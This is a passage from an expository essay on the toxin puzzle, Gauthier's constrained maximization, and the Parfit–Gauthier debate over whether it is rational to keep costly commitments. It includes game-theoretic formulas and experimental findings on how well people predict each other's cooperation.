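Some philosophers think that she can intend to drink, because drinking would be rational. Gauthier argued that it would be rational because intending to drink and then drinking is better for her than doing neither. Levy agreed that it is better, since $1 million is worth a day of illness, but denied that this makes drinking rational. In the afternoon she will have the money whether or not she drinks, so drinking will only make her ill. He also rejected the suggestion that her intention is a promise to herself that she ought to keep. She made it only to get richer, so it gives her at most a practical reason to drink, which the pain outweighs. If Levy is right, one popular argument that she can win the money fails, but that doesn't prove she can't win it.

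It also does not show that Kavka's explanation is right. *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs* (Mele 1992) describes Ted, who has no reason to drink the toxin but can still win. An evil genius will make sure that Ted drinks any nonlethal toxin near him. When Ted hears the billionaire's offer, he knows that he will drink the toxin anyway and that he can only affect whether he does so intentionally. He therefore forms the intention and collects $1 million. Drinking still gains him nothing, but he has no reason to drop the intention, because dropping it would not save him from the illness.

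Mele concluded that ordinary people fail for a different reason. They are convinced that they won't even try to drink the toxin, so they can't intend to drink it. Similarly, Parfit's stranded traveller can't decide to pay while knowing that he won't.

Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, tried to explain where this conviction comes from. He distinguished reasons that justify an act from motives that explain it. A motive can explain a terrible crime without justifying it, and weak-willed people often intend to do things they consider unjustified. He argued that intending an act therefore doesn't require a justification, but does require that the person not believe she will have no motive that could explain her doing it intentionally. An ordinary person does believe this about drinking the toxin. Ted doesn't, because having formed the intention, with no reason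 to revoke it, will give him a motive.

It is a little odd to count Ted's intention as his motive for carrying it out, because that raises the question of why an intention couldn't be a motive for anyone else. The best answer is that other people can avoid the illness by changing their minds, so they have a reason to revoke the intention and expect to do so. But Rudy-Hiller allows that people sometimes do things merely because they have decided to. Kavka also made an exception for people who take pride in never releasing themselves from a promise to themselves. Such a person might win the money simply by deciding to drink the toxin, and would then drink it. The puzzle is therefore good evidence that people who expect to reconsider can't form the intention, but much weaker evidence that no rational person could.

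### Reading an intention and forecasting an act

The woman with the toxin and the hitchhiker would each gain from being ready to do something later that leaves them worse off, and each will already have the reward when it is time to act. But the billionaire's scanner detects the woman's present intention to drink, and the billionaire doesn't care whether she actually drinks the toxin. The driver wants his fare, so he has to predict whether the hitchhiker will pay.

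A driver who predicts actions perfectly gives lifts only to people who will pay, but a perfect scanner of intentions guarantees only that the people who pass meant to keep their word when they were scanned. Suppose that at midnight the woman intends to drink the toxin the next day, because she hasn't thought carefully about the afternoon. The next day she looks at the vial, realizes she would gain nothing by drinking it, and pours it away. She keeps the $1 million, and the scan was accurate. This could happen even though, as Kavka's argument shows, she couldn't have planned it.

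Someone who knew at midnight exactly how she would reason in the afternoon, and learned nothing new in between, couldn't intend to drink the toxin and then change her mind. She would already know she was going to change it, so she couldn't sincerely intend to drink. Detecting her intention is therefore as good as predicting her act, and she can collect the money only if she will actually drink. Other people may misjudge themselves or learn something unexpected, which leaves a gap between what they intend and what they do. Experience should narrow that gap, because a woman who won $1 million and then changed her mind would find it harder to believe, if she received the offer again, that she would drink this time.

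Rudy-Hiller distinguishes whether a person can form the intention from whether it will last. His account addresses the first question. The philosopher Michael Bratman addressed the second, arguing that a person can't rationally commit to a plan if she fully expects to regret having followed it through.

The gap between intention and action matters more to the driver than to the billionaire, because the driver loses money when a sincere traveller changes her mind. Suppose that 30% of the travellers who break their promise sincerely intended to pay while they were in the desert. A driver with a perfect lie detector trusts all of them, so his false-trust rate is 30% even though he never misreads anyone's intention. To predict which travellers will still intend to pay after the journey, he has to look at their characters or their records.

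In nuclear deterrence, everyone might benefit if a government changed its mind about retaliating. A government that sincerely intended to retaliate, but decided against it after an attack, would have had all the protection the intention could give and would still avoid a pointless massacre. But if its leaders expect to change their minds, they don't sincerely intend to retaliate, and their opponent's spies may find this out.

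In *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, Wapner (2024) calculated what a person should do if the scanner is an imperfect lie detector. Let M be the value of the prize and T the harm from the illness, in the same units. Let a be the probability that the detector accepts a true statement, and b the probability that it catches a lie. Someone who intends to drink and says so can expect aM − T. Someone who falsely claims that intention can expect (1 − b)M. In his example, M is 1,000,000, T is 100,000, a is 0.9 and b is 0.8.

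| What she intends | She tells the truth | She lies about it |
|---|---|---|
| To drink the toxin | 800,000 | 700,000 |
| Not to drink it | 100,000 | 200,000 |

Under the model, the best choice is to intend to drink and say so. Wapner admits that this fails, because a rational person who knows that she will have no reason to drink can't intend to. The best she can do is lie and hope that the detector misses it, which gives her a 20% chance of winning. He compares her to a golfer who knows that an injury will stop her from finishing her swing. The end of the swing can't affect a ball that has already left the club, but she still can't hit the ball properly if she knows she won't finish.

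Another limitation of the model is that it assumes nobody changes her mind after the test, so everyone who intends to drink becomes ill, including people whom the detector wrongly rejects. If people who intend to drink do so with probability s, they can expect aM − sT. Someone who sincerely intended to drink but always changed her mind would expect 900,000, more than any option in the table.

With s fixed at 1, the detector in effect forecasts an act, and honest drinkers do better than liars when T/M is less than a + b − 1. If the detector is right about true and false statements with the same probability p, then p must exceed 0.5 + T/(2M), or 0.55 in the example. The same formula gives the threshold of 0.5005 in Newcomb's problem, where T is the $1,000 a person gives up by taking only the opaque box.

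Wapner put the accuracy of existing lie detectors at roughly 70% to 80%, well above 55%. Researchers could therefore make the offer to real people and see whether those people think they must drink the toxin to prove they intended to. He knew of no study that had tried this.

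## How well must others be able to read you? From 1986

In the hitchhiker case, only the driver has to read the other person, but when two people make an agreement that either could break, each has to read the other. In *Leviathan*, Thomas Hobbes described a character called the Foole, who thought it reasonable to break a covenant whenever doing so benefited him. Hobbes answered that nobody would knowingly accept such a person as a partner, so he could prosper only through other people's mistakes. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier worked out how rare those mistakes have to be for keeping agreements to be rational.

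### The constrained maximizer

Gauthier's main example was the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. On a scale from 0 to 1, a player gets 1 for defecting against a cooperator, u″ if both cooperate, u′ if both defect, and 0 for cooperating with a defector.

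A straightforward maximizer always does what is best for him given what he expects others to do, so he defects. A constrained maximizer cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, as long as this leaves her better off than if everyone defected. She defects against everyone else.

How well an agent does depends on how well others can judge her dispositions. Agents are transparent if others know their dispositions for certain, and opaque if others cannot tell at all. Gauthier thought real people are translucent, meaning others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing, but not with certainty.

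Gauthier considered arguments for both straightforward and constrained maximization when agents are transparent. The argument for straightforward maximization treats other people's conduct as fixed. If they will cooperate, defecting gains more, and if they will defect, cooperating is foolish. The argument for constraint is that their conduct depends on the disposition they see. Constrained maximizers cooperate with someone who shares their disposition and defect against someone who doesn't, so a transparent straightforward maximizer never gets the chance to exploit them. The disagreement resembles the one over Newcomb's problem, where people who take both boxes treat the contents as fixed.

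For translucent agents, Gauthier calculated how reliable the reading has to be. Let r be the share of constrained maximizers in the population, p the chance that two of them recognize each other and cooperate, and q the chance that one of them mistakes a straightforward maximizer for a cooperator. If no one ever cooperated, everyone would get u′. A constrained maximizer gains u″ − u′ whenever she meets another and they recognize each other, and loses u′ whenever a straightforward maximizer fools her. She can therefore expect

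u′ + rp(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)qu′.

A straightforward maximizer gains 1 − u′ whenever he fools a constrained one, so he can expect

u′ + rq(1 − u′).

Constraint pays when the first amount is larger. Dividing through by rq(u″ − u′) gives

p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/[r(u″ − u′)].

Gauthier's condition adds a term to the hitchhiker's condition. Being trusted is worth 1 − u′ to someone who then defects, and u″ − u′ to someone who then cooperates. If we call these B and B − c, the first term on the right is B/(B − c), which is exactly what t/f must exceed in the keeper/breaker formula from the desert. The second term covers the losses that constrained maximizers suffer when they are fooled. The hitchhiker never risks these losses because the driver has already helped her by the time she pays.

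If u′ is 1/3 and u″ is 2/3, the first term is 2 and the second is (1 − r)/r. In an evenly divided population, p/q has to exceed 3, so constrained maximizers must recognize each other more than three times as often as straightforward maximizers fool them. The required ratio is about 2.1 if nine people in ten are constrained and 11 if only one in ten is. Transparent agents meet the condition because q is zero, but opaque agents never do, because p equals q and a ratio of 1 is too low in any prisoner's dilemma.

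### Who else is choosing?

The formula assumes that two constrained maximizers who fail to recognize each other both defect. But one may recognize the other without being recognized. She then cooperates, and her partner exploits her by mistake. Franssen's *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (1994) improved Gauthier's argument by allowing for this accidental exploitation.

In the example above, the correction favors constraint. Suppose each constrained maximizer trusts another with probability 0.8 and a straightforward maximizer with probability 0.25, and that all these judgments are independent. Two constrained maximizers then recognize each other with a probability of only 0.64, so p/q is 2.56, too low for an evenly divided population. But when one constrained maximizer exploits another by mistake, the exploiter gains 2/3 over mutual defection and the partner loses 1/3, and each is equally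 likely to be in either position. Once these mistakes are counted, constrained maximizers expect 0.425 and straightforward ones about 0.417.

Franssen's main and more damaging objection was that Gauthier's reasoning may apply only to a single actor who enters a population whose members follow fixed rules. If two rational actors each choose a disposition, neither can treat the other's disposition as a fact about the environment. This difficulty already appears in the simple version of the example, with p = 0.6 and q = 0.2.

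| Her disposition | The other is constrained | The other is straightforward |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Straightforward | 0.47 | 0.33 |

Each of the two people should choose constraint if they expect the other to choose it, and straightforward maximization if they expect that instead, so two straightforward maximizers would have no reason to change. Showing that constraint is best among people who already practise it doesn't show how rational people would come to practise it. Franssen concluded that two rational actors would both choose constraint only under very demanding assumptions.

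In *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, Sobel raised a related doubt. Gauthier has each person choose a disposition while taking everyone else's as fixed, but an agent may believe that some of those dispositions depend on her own.

Sobel also rejected Gauthier's claim that constrained maximizers must exclude straightforward ones or there would be no benefits left to share. In his three-person example, two constrained maximizers cooperate and get 3 each, while a straightforward maximizer defects and still benefits. If one of the two were a straightforward maximizer instead, the other would foresee having to cooperate alone, which is worth only 1 to her, and would defect. Everyone would then get 2. Each of the two is therefore better off as a constrained maximizer, even though they do not exclude the free rider.

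The philosopher Richmond Campbell pointed out in 1988 that even two constrained maximizers who recognize each other perfectly might not cooperate. Each is disposed to cooperate if the other will, so they could both cooperate, or both defect because each expects the other to.

In *On David Gauthier’s Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, Sugden describes two footballers with a similar problem. One has to pass left or right, and the other has to run left or right to meet the ball. They have a 10% chance of scoring if both choose left, an 11% chance if both choose right, and no chance otherwise. If each asks only what he should do given what he expects of the other, neither has a reason to choose right until he knows the other will. The problem disappears if they ask what they should do together.

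Sugden interprets constrained maximization as a form of this "team reasoning". This partly answers Franssen, since two people who ask which dispositions they should have together will choose constraint in the table above. But it assumes that rational people ask that question, and Gauthier hoped to start from people who each maximize their own utility. Sugden also defends Gauthier against critics who think that cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma is irrational by definition. He suggests that payoffs should record what each player would prefer if no one else's choices were involved. Whether a rational player must defect is then open to argument.

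Gauthier revised the argument in 1994 with a theory of deliberation, and by 2013 he had given up the idea that rational cooperation is a constraint on maximizing.

### Signals that are hard to fake

Gauthier's condition specifies how readable people must be, but it doesn't explain why they would be readable at all. A straightforward maximizer has a strong incentive to look like a constrained one.

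The economist Robert Frank offered an explanation in a 1987 article, *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function, Would He Want One with a Conscience?*, and in his book *Passions Within Reason* (1988). People who feel guilty when they cheat have a reason to keep their word even if nobody would find out. Guilt works like one of Schelling's penalties, except that other people can't inspect it directly. Frank argued that they can still often detect it, because emotions come with blushes, changes in the voice and movements of facial muscles that few people can produce at will.

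He also explained why a record of honesty could be informative, even though a clever cheat would try to build one. The gain from cheating usually comes immediately and the damage to reputation comes later, so people who give too much weight to the present, like the saver in Strotz's work, will cheat more often than is good for them. Guilt helps them resist because it is also immediate. A long record of honesty is thus some evidence of a conscience, and not just of good calculation.

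Frank didn't expect honest people to take over completely. Suppose that partners get 4 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect, and that someone who defects against a cooperator gets 6 and leaves the cooperator with nothing. A cooperator can give up 1 to study potential partners closely enough to be sure of finding another cooperator, which leaves her with 3. If she doesn't study them, and a share h of the population cooperates, she can expect 4h. Scrutiny is worthwhile only when h is below 75%.

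When more than 75% of people cooperate, cooperators stop checking their partners. Defectors then average more than 5, which is more than any cooperator gets, so their numbers grow. When fewer than 75% cooperate, all cooperators check. They find each other and get 3, while defectors are left with each other and get 2, so the cooperators' numbers grow. The population settles at about 75% cooperators. Defectors who mimic cooperators survive because cooperators don't find it worthwhile to look carefully when defectors are rare.

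On this account, the false-trust rate f depends partly on how hard people look and partly on how much a face reveals. The account also works only if the signals remain hard to fake. Someone who could blush without feeling guilty would be trusted and still be free to cheat, so Frank had to assume that such people were rare, or at least detectable with some effort.

### How well people predict each other

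Frank tested this with the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan in *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993). Strangers met in groups of three and talked for up to half an hour. Each person then played a single prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two, in private and for money, and predicted what they would do. The experimenters added a random amount to the payments so that nobody could work out who had defected.

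About 74% of the choices were cooperative. Players were right 81% of the time when they predicted that a partner would cooperate and 57% of the time when they predicted defection. Random guesses would have been right 74% and 26% of the time, respectively.

The keeper/breaker formula uses the reverse of these rates, namely how often cooperators and defectors were each trusted. The figures imply that players expected cooperation in roughly four cases out of five, and that they trusted about 89% of the people who cooperated and 60% of those who defected. With t = 0.89 and f = 0.60, f/t is about 0.67, so keepers do better when keeping their word costs less than a third of what being trusted is worth. A traveller whose life is worth far more to her than the fare meets that condition, but she doesn't if the rescue is worth $100 and the fare is $60. In Gauthier's example with u′ = 1/3 and u″ = 2/3,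 the ratio of recognition to false trust has to be above 2 even if everyone else is constrained, so the ratio of about 1.5 here would also be too low.

These players were right 76% of the time, only slightly better than the 74% they would have scored by predicting that everyone would cooperate. But if people followed that rule, they would trust every defector, and no one would have a reason to be a keeper. The players' advantage came from picking out some of the defectors. Some of it may also have come from rapport. Two people who got on well could both cooperate and both expect cooperation, even if neither had learned much about how the other treats people in general.

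In *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?*, Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven (2012) studied contestants on a television game show, who played for much larger sums. At the end of the show, two contestants each chose whether to share the prize or try to take it all. People in a laboratory watched recordings and estimated the probability that each contestant would share, before and after the contestants talked. The observers correctly expected women, and contestants who volunteered a promise, to share more often. They could also tell truth from lies to some extent when the host asked a contestant directly about their intentions.

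But on average, the observers' estimates were only 7 percentage points higher for contestants who shared than for those who didn't. If a driver trusted keepers 50% of the time and breakers 43%, keepers would do better than breakers only when the fare was below 14% of the value of the rescue. Talking to someone for half an hour may reveal more than watching them on a screen, although the stakes and measures differed too much for a direct comparison.

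### Thinking that others might notice

A person who believes she is readable may cooperate whether or not she is. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass developed a theory of such "translucent players" in 2013. Game theory usually assumes that if one player switches strategy, the others carry on as before. Halpern and Pass let a player believe that the others might detect the switch and respond to it. Capraro and Halpern (2014) used this idea in *Translucent Players* to explain why people cooperate in experiments even when defecting would earn them more.

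Suppose each of two players can pay $2 to give the other $6. One of them intends to pay and thinks there is an 80% chance that her partner will too. Her expected gain is 0.8 × 6 − 2, or $2.80. If she decides to keep her money instead, she thinks her partner will notice with probability α and keep his as well. Her expected gain is then 0.8 × 6 × (1 − α), so she does better to pay if α is above about 42%. If the gift were worth $10 instead of $6, an α above 25% would be enough. This fits the common experimental finding that people cooperate more when cooperation creates more value.

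Capraro and Halpern (2016) mention larger pupils as a sign of deception, and the "tells" by which professional poker players read an opponent's hand. Subjects in most laboratory experiments can't see each other, so such signs can't give them away. Capraro and Halpern suggest that people bring their beliefs to the laboratory from everyday life, where others often notice these signs.

Gauthier used "translucent" for people whose dispositions others can partly see. In Halpern and Pass's model, players believe that if they change their plan, the other player may find out and act differently. Even a straightforward maximizer would then cooperate, because switching to defection could lead the other player to defect too. If the other player has already made an irrevocable choice, switching can't change it, and cooperation can be rewarded only if the other player predicted it before choosing.

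### Prediction from ordinary facts

In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Radford Neal (2026) describes how a predictor could make useful forecasts without reading faces or minds. Groups of people differ on average in almost everything they do, so they probably also differ in how often they take one box in Newcomb's problem. A predictor could therefore sort participants by education, birthplace or even brain volume, and forecast from what people in each category usually choose.

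In one of Neal's examples, 80% of participants belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% to a category in which 55% do. If the predictor always forecasts the more common choice in a category, it is right for about 73% of those who take one box and 89% of those who take both. To make these two rates equal, Neal has the predictor forecast one box for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9% of the larger one. It is then right for 77% of those who take one box and 77% of those who take both. In another example, with three categories, the predictor's accuracy is 70.7%. EDT starts to recommend taking one box when accuracy reaches 50.05%.

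The predictor would have to find out how often people in each category take one box, and it can't just ask them, because people often don't do what they said they would when real money is at stake. Neal's solution is to deceive them. The predictor tells a sample of people that it has a certain accuracy, perhaps bribes others to confirm this, and watches what they choose. If the results don't allow predictions of that accuracy, it tries again with a new sample and a lower figure. Eventually the accuracy it claims should match what it can achieve, and it can start making honest offers. With 20 yes-or-no facts about each person, there would be more than a million categories, but a statistical model that considers the facts only in pairs would need 231 parameters.

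The closest thing to a real test is a 1992 experiment by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky. They told 40 people that a computer program had used their earlier choices, mostly in prisoner's dilemmas, to predict what they would do in a Newcomb problem worth a small sum. The program didn't exist, but 65% of the participants took one box. Afterwards, Shafir and Tversky found a simple rule, based on the earlier choices, that would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the people who took one box and 71% of those who took both. Neal warns that these figures are probably too high, because Shafir and Tversky chose the rule to fit the same 40 people.

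Rates like these are better than those of Frank's conversational groups, but they don't give people the same reason to be honest. Suppose a driver uses the two categories from Neal's first example, with keepers in place of people who take one box, and stops for everyone in the smaller category and nobody in the larger one. His hit rate is 0.73 and his false-trust rate 0.11, so by the formula keepers do better than breakers whenever the fare is below 86% of the value of the rescue. But he treats keepers and breakers alike within each category, and keepers do better on average only because a larger share of them belong to the category he trusts. A breaker who became a keeper without changing category would pay more fares and get no more lifts. People can get more lifts by becoming honest only if the driver looks at something that would change too, such as the blush that Frank thought comes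 with a conscience.

A participant in Newcomb's problem must also ask whether the predictor's accuracy applies to her. Neal discusses a story in which a philosophy graduate student learns that the predictor asked her only one question, whether she was a philosophy graduate student. She knows that nearly all such students take both boxes, so she can work out before she chooses that the opaque box is empty. Her choice then gives no further evidence about what is inside.

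If she doesn't know her category, perhaps because it depends on a gene or the size of her brain, she should use the predictor's overall accuracy. If she knows her category but has no idea how its members tend to choose, her own choice is some evidence of what they do, and so of what the predictor forecast. Neal calculated the strength of this evidence when the predictor is 70% accurate overall and she initially considers every rate of one-boxing equally likely. With two categories of equal size, she should be exactly 70% confident that the forecast matches her choice. If the categories contain 80% and 20% of participants, she should be about 72% confident if she is in the larger one and 63% if she is in the smaller.

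She will also know things about herself that the predictor doesn't, such as whether she has developed a headache while deliberating. With two equal categories, if she knows that some fact of this kind distinguishes her and a fifth of participants from the rest, her confidence should fall to about 56%, which is still high enough for EDT to recommend taking one box. Neal thinks she should take both, because the forecast depends only on statistics that her choice can't affect. In his view, a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate her thoughts, and she should then take one box because she couldn't tell whether she was the real participant or the simulation.

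## Is it rational to keep the commitment when the time comes?

If the driver reads people well enough, a traveller is better off being someone who pays. But by the time she reaches the cash machine, he has already predicted what she will do and driven her to town, so she would be $1,000 richer if she walked away. Parfit and Gauthier both thought that a traveller whom others can read is better off with a trustworthy character, but they disagreed about whether that makes it rational for her to pay.

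### Rational irrationality

Parfit examined the Self-interest Theory. Under this theory, each person's rational aim is for her own life to go as well as possible, and it is irrational for her to do what she believes will be worse for her. The theory applies to everything she can change, including her character. If the traveller could make herself trustworthy, it would be irrational not to, because being trustworthy would get her home. But under the same theory, it would be irrational to pay the driver later, because she would believe that paying was worse for her.

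Parfit saw no contradiction in this. On the Self-interest Theory, the traveller's aim is to live well, and acting rationally matters only as far as it helps her do that. If she can't have the best character without sometimes acting against her own interests, she is still better off having that character and occasionally acting irrationally.

In Parfit's main example, a robber breaks into a man's house, orders him to open a safe full of gold, and threatens to shoot his children one by one if he refuses. The police are at least 15 minutes away, and the robber may kill the whole family even if he gets the gold, because they could identify his car. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane, then tells the robber that he loves his children, so please kill them. Threats no longer work on him, and the robber can only flee. Taking the drug was rational, but what the man does under its influence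 is irrational. Parfit concluded that an act can be irrational even if it comes from a motive that was rational to acquire and would be irrational to lose.

The same reasoning applies to Kavka's toxin. It would be rational for the woman to make herself intend to drink it, if she could, but drinking it would still be irrational.

Parfit also asked whether people could have good reason to believe that keeping costly promises is rational simply because the belief would be useful. Suppose everybody is transparent, and nobody can be trustworthy without holding this belief. Under the Self-interest Theory, it would then be rational for people to acquire it, perhaps by paying a hypnotist who also makes them forget the visit. Parfit argued that this is no evidence for the belief. If the Self-interest Theory is true, the belief is false, because it contradicts the theory. If the theory is false, its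 implications about what people should believe don't matter.

### The farmer who is moving to Florida

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, defended the opposite view with a story adapted from David Hume. Two farmers would each do better if they harvested together than if they harvested alone. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later, so the neighbour has to help first. The farmer is selling up after the harvest and retiring to Florida, and he doesn't care about his neighbour, so returning the help would be a pure cost to him. He is also a poor liar, and his neighbour is a good judge of sincerity. If he always does what will make his life go best from then on, he knows that he won't return the help. He therefore can't sincerely promise to, and he harvests alone. (Gauthier wrote of "assurances" because he wanted to set aside the moral side of promising.)

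Gauthier rejected the view that harvesting alone is the best a rational person can do here, just as a bad liar has to go without the benefits of lying. He argued that rationality, unlike a lack of talent, does not limit what people can do. A rational person uses her reasons to choose among the acts possible for her. If those reasons come from the aim of living well, it would be strange if following them successfully gave her a worse life than she could have had.

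Another suggestion is that the farmer weighs his reasons differently over time. Before the harvest, he gives most weight to the fact that promising and returning the help is a good plan, but afterwards he gives most weight to the burden of returning it. Gauthier pointed out that the farmer can foresee this change, so he cannot make a sincere promise before the harvest.

That left Parfit's proposal that the farmer should talk himself into a false belief about what is rational. Gauthier accepted that a false belief can be worth having, because beliefs can be judged by their truth, which does not depend on how people reason. He denied that acts have a similar independent standard. Even if one could call an act successful when it is part of the best life available from that moment on, he saw no reason to aim at such acts if a person who deliberates differently can expect a better life.

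Gauthier proposed judging ways of deliberating by their overall effect on a person's life, including the acts they make possible as well as the acts they select. A farmer who deliberates in a way that will lead him to return help can sincerely promise to return it, and the promise gets him the help. Gauthier concluded that this way of deliberating is rational, and that returning the help is rational too, even though the farmer would gain by not doing it.

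The farmer would do even better if he promised sincerely, got the help and then broke his word. But he can't plan this, just as Kavka's woman can't plan to go back on her intention to drink. The best plan he can choose is to make the promise and keep it.

### Which promises to keep

Gauthier didn't think people should keep every sincere promise. Suppose someone promises to meet a friend tomorrow whatever happens, forgetting that she needs the time to prepare for an important interview. If the meeting hardly matters, she should break the promise.

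If people needed to keep only the promises that were rational to make, it would be hard to rely on their promises. Suppose a buyer offers $100 for something the owner would have sold for $50. He takes the object, realizes that he offered too much, and keeps his money because the offer was irrational. A seller who knew that he reasoned like this would be foolish to deal with him, since he might come to regard any offer as excessive.

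Gauthier's solution was to compare keeping the promise with never having made it. A person should keep her promise if, when the time comes, she expects to end up at least as well off as she would have been without it. If the object is worth $120 to the buyer, paying $100 leaves him $20 better off than if he had made no offer, so he should pay. The woman with the interview would have been better off promising nothing, so she is free to do whatever is best for her now.

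By this test, the hitchhiker should pay, because being alive and $1,000 poorer is much better than being left in the desert. The woman with the toxin should drink it, because getting a million dollars and being ill for a day is better than getting neither.

Gauthier supported his verdict on the toxin with another comparison. In it, the woman can have herself strapped to a couch just before midnight, with a tube in her mouth and a time lock that will release the toxin in the morning. If the billionaire accepted this as evidence of her intention, the money would be worth both the miserable night and the illness. But if she can simply decide to drink, she gets the same money without the night on the couch, so Gauthier thought it mad not to be the sort of person who would drink.

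His opponents can agree that making up her mind would be the best option if she could do it. Levy objects that once she has the money, drinking can only make her ill. This assumes that she should look only at the consequences from then on, which Gauthier denied. Parfit, in turn, rejected Gauthier's assumption that an act is rational if it comes from a way of deliberating that makes the person's life go better.

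### Threats and bad luck

Promises come due after they have worked, and threats come due after they have failed. Gauthier's test therefore treats them very differently.

In his example, two farms share a lane to the public road. The farmer at the far end decides to stop helping with the upkeep, because the farmer nearer the road needs the lane anyway and will maintain it alone. The nearer farmer threatens to let it fall into ruin if he stops. Suppose the lane is worth 10 to her, and the upkeep costs her 6 alone or 3 if they share it. She gets 7 if the threat works, 4 if she never makes it and maintains the lane alone, and 0 if it fails and she carries it out. Beforehand, the threat looks worthwhile if it has more than a four in seven chance of working. But if it fails, carrying it out leaves her worse off than if she had never made it, so by Gauthier's test she shouldn't carry it out. She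 can work this out in advance, so she can't sincerely make the threat.

Gauthier had argued in 1984 that if it is rational to form an intention to retaliate, it is also rational to retaliate when deterrence fails. On that view, Kavka's small country should resist an invasion, because being disposed to resist cuts its expected loss from 30 to 5. On the 1994 view it should surrender, because by resisting it would lose 100, more than the 60 it would have lost if it had made no threat and been invaded anyway. Gauthier admitted some embarrassment and withdrew his earlier defence of deterrence.

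The test also rules out some promises that both parties would want. In another of Gauthier's examples, how burdensome it is to return help depends on luck, and the first party must decide whether to help before either knows the outcome.

| What happens | Helper gets | Promiser gets |
|---|---|---|
| No help is given | 9 | 5 |
| Help is given and returned, with good luck (80%) | 10 | 8 |
| Help is given and returned, with bad luck (20%) | 10 | 0 |
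| Help is given but not returned | 0 | 10 |

If the promiser will return the help whatever happens, he can expect 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0, or 6.4, compared with 5 if he gets no help. The helper gets 10 instead of 9, so both gain from the deal. But if the promiser has bad luck, keeping his word leaves him with 0, and he would have had 5 without the promise. By Gauthier's test he should then break it. The only promise he can make is therefore to return the help if his luck is good, which is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0, or 8, to the helper. She would rather have 9, so she doesn't help, and both lose the benefit of the deal.

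Gauthier had previously held that a person should keep a commitment if it was reasonable to make, given what she knew at the time. That rule would preserve the deal, but it would also require people to carry out failed threats that had been reasonable to make. He now thought the rule ignored what people learn after making a commitment. A woman whose threat has failed knows that making it was a mistake, however sensible it seemed, and carrying it out would make things worse. The farmer whose neighbour has helped him has not learned that his promise was a mistake, because it got him the help he wanted.

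### Policies and apocalyptic threats

Gauthier recovered some of these commitments by applying the test to policies as well as single acts. A farmer who expects many risky exchanges can adopt a policy of always returning help. When he has bad luck, he compares himself with someone who never had the policy. Each good outcome puts him 3 ahead of that person and each bad one puts him 5 behind, so after two good outcomes he can have a bad one and still be ahead. He can also count future benefits. If the bad outcome comes first, four more exchanges with an expected gain of 1.4 each would cover the loss.

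Threats can pass the test in the same way. If the farmer on the lane often makes threats like this one, she gains 3 from each success and loses 4 from each failure, so two successes are enough to make up for one failure. Gauthier's own example was a firm that retaliates whenever its competitors cut prices. This reasoning would also change Selten's chain-store paradox. Suppose the incumbent in the entry game has scared entrants away from nine towns, gaining 54. If it fights in the tenth and last town, it loses 3 but is still far better off than if it had never had the policy. By Gauthier's test it should fight, even though it has no reputation left to protect. Selten's argument starts from the incumbent giving in at the last town, so it fails if entrants know that the incumbent reasons this way.

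Some threats are irrational to carry out even as part of a policy. Gauthier called a threat apocalyptic if carrying it out would bring utter disaster on the person who made it, a disaster that no gains from other threats could make up for. If the threat failed, carrying it out would leave her worse off than if she had never had the policy. She therefore wouldn't carry it out, so she can't sincerely make it. This is true however unlikely the threat is to fail. A nuclear threat that invites national destruction seems to be the kind of case he meant to exclude.

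Gauthier recognized a drawback to his view, because an apocalyptic threat might be the only thing that could save someone from serious misfortune. But someone able to make such threats might one day have to carry one out and knowingly ruin her own life. He concluded that no account of reasons can guarantee that acting on them will look best from every point in a person's life. He also suspected that threats might be useless among fully rational people, who could adopt a policy of resisting them.

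### The coconut

Parfit's fullest reply is *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit 2001), though he wrote it in 1994 to answer a different essay by Gauthier. In its example, two men share a desert island. One has a bomb and uses threats to try to enslave the other, who makes himself ignore all threats. He reasonably expects this to end the threats, since both men are transparent. But in a careless moment the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut.

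Gauthier once held that it is rational to act on a disposition if acquiring it was a good bet. On that view the man should refuse to hand over the coconut, and die. Gauthier later added that the person must still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made his life go better. The man can then hand over the coconut, since learning to ignore threats now looks like a terrible mistake. But suppose he would have died some time ago if he hadn't learned to ignore threats. The disposition has then made his life longer and better overall, even if he dies today because of it, so the revised view also implies that he should refuse. Parfit added to the example that a rescue party has just landed, so the man will soon be free if he can stay alive.

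Gauthier could avoid this by requiring the disposition to be useful at the time of acting. But once the neighbour has helped, the farmer's trustworthiness is no longer useful to him. The farmer would then do better to stop being trustworthy for just long enough to break his promise, and Gauthier could no longer conclude that keeping it is rational, which is the conclusion he most wanted.

The policy test in *Assure and Threaten* seems open to the same objection, because it also counts past benefits. One reply is that the man should have adopted a policy with an exception for fatal threats, but Parfit supposed that only an unqualified policy would have protected him. It is still hard to see why a policy that saved the man years ago should make it rational for him to die over a coconut.

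Gauthier had also argued that nobody can consistently adopt a policy and call the acts it requires irrational. Parfit replied that such a policy doesn't require the acts. The farmer gets his neighbour's help because of his disposition, and returning the help is only an unwelcome side effect of that disposition. This reply works well if the neighbour has a scanner that detects intentions. It is weaker if the neighbour predicts acts perfectly, because then only people who would return the help receive it. Even then, returning the help doesn't cause the neighbour to have helped, so Parfit could still say that the farmer gains nothing by returning it.

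Parfit thought that Gauthier's case rested in the end on how useful it would be to believe his theory. Parfit imagined a demon who rewards people for believing that an act is rational only if the agent is called Bertie and wears a pink bow tie. This belief would be very useful, but it would still be false. Gauthier had accepted that a demon could make it worthwhile to hold false beliefs about rationality.

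### Resolute choice and later regret

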